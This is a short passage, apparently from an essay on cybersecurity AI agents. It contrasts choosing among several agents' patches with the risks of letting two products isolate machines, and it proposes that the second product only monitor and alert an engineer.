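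In the best test of diversity so far, which concerned patches, Team Atlanta got better repairs by choosing among several agents' candidates than by relying on one agent. But a company can discard a bad patch before installing it, while a wrong containment takes effect at once. If two products can each isolate any machine, either can isolate one wrongly, and an attacker has two powerful tools to hijack. The company could instead allow the second product only to monitor, and have it alert an engineer when the first starts disconnecting an unusual number of machines.
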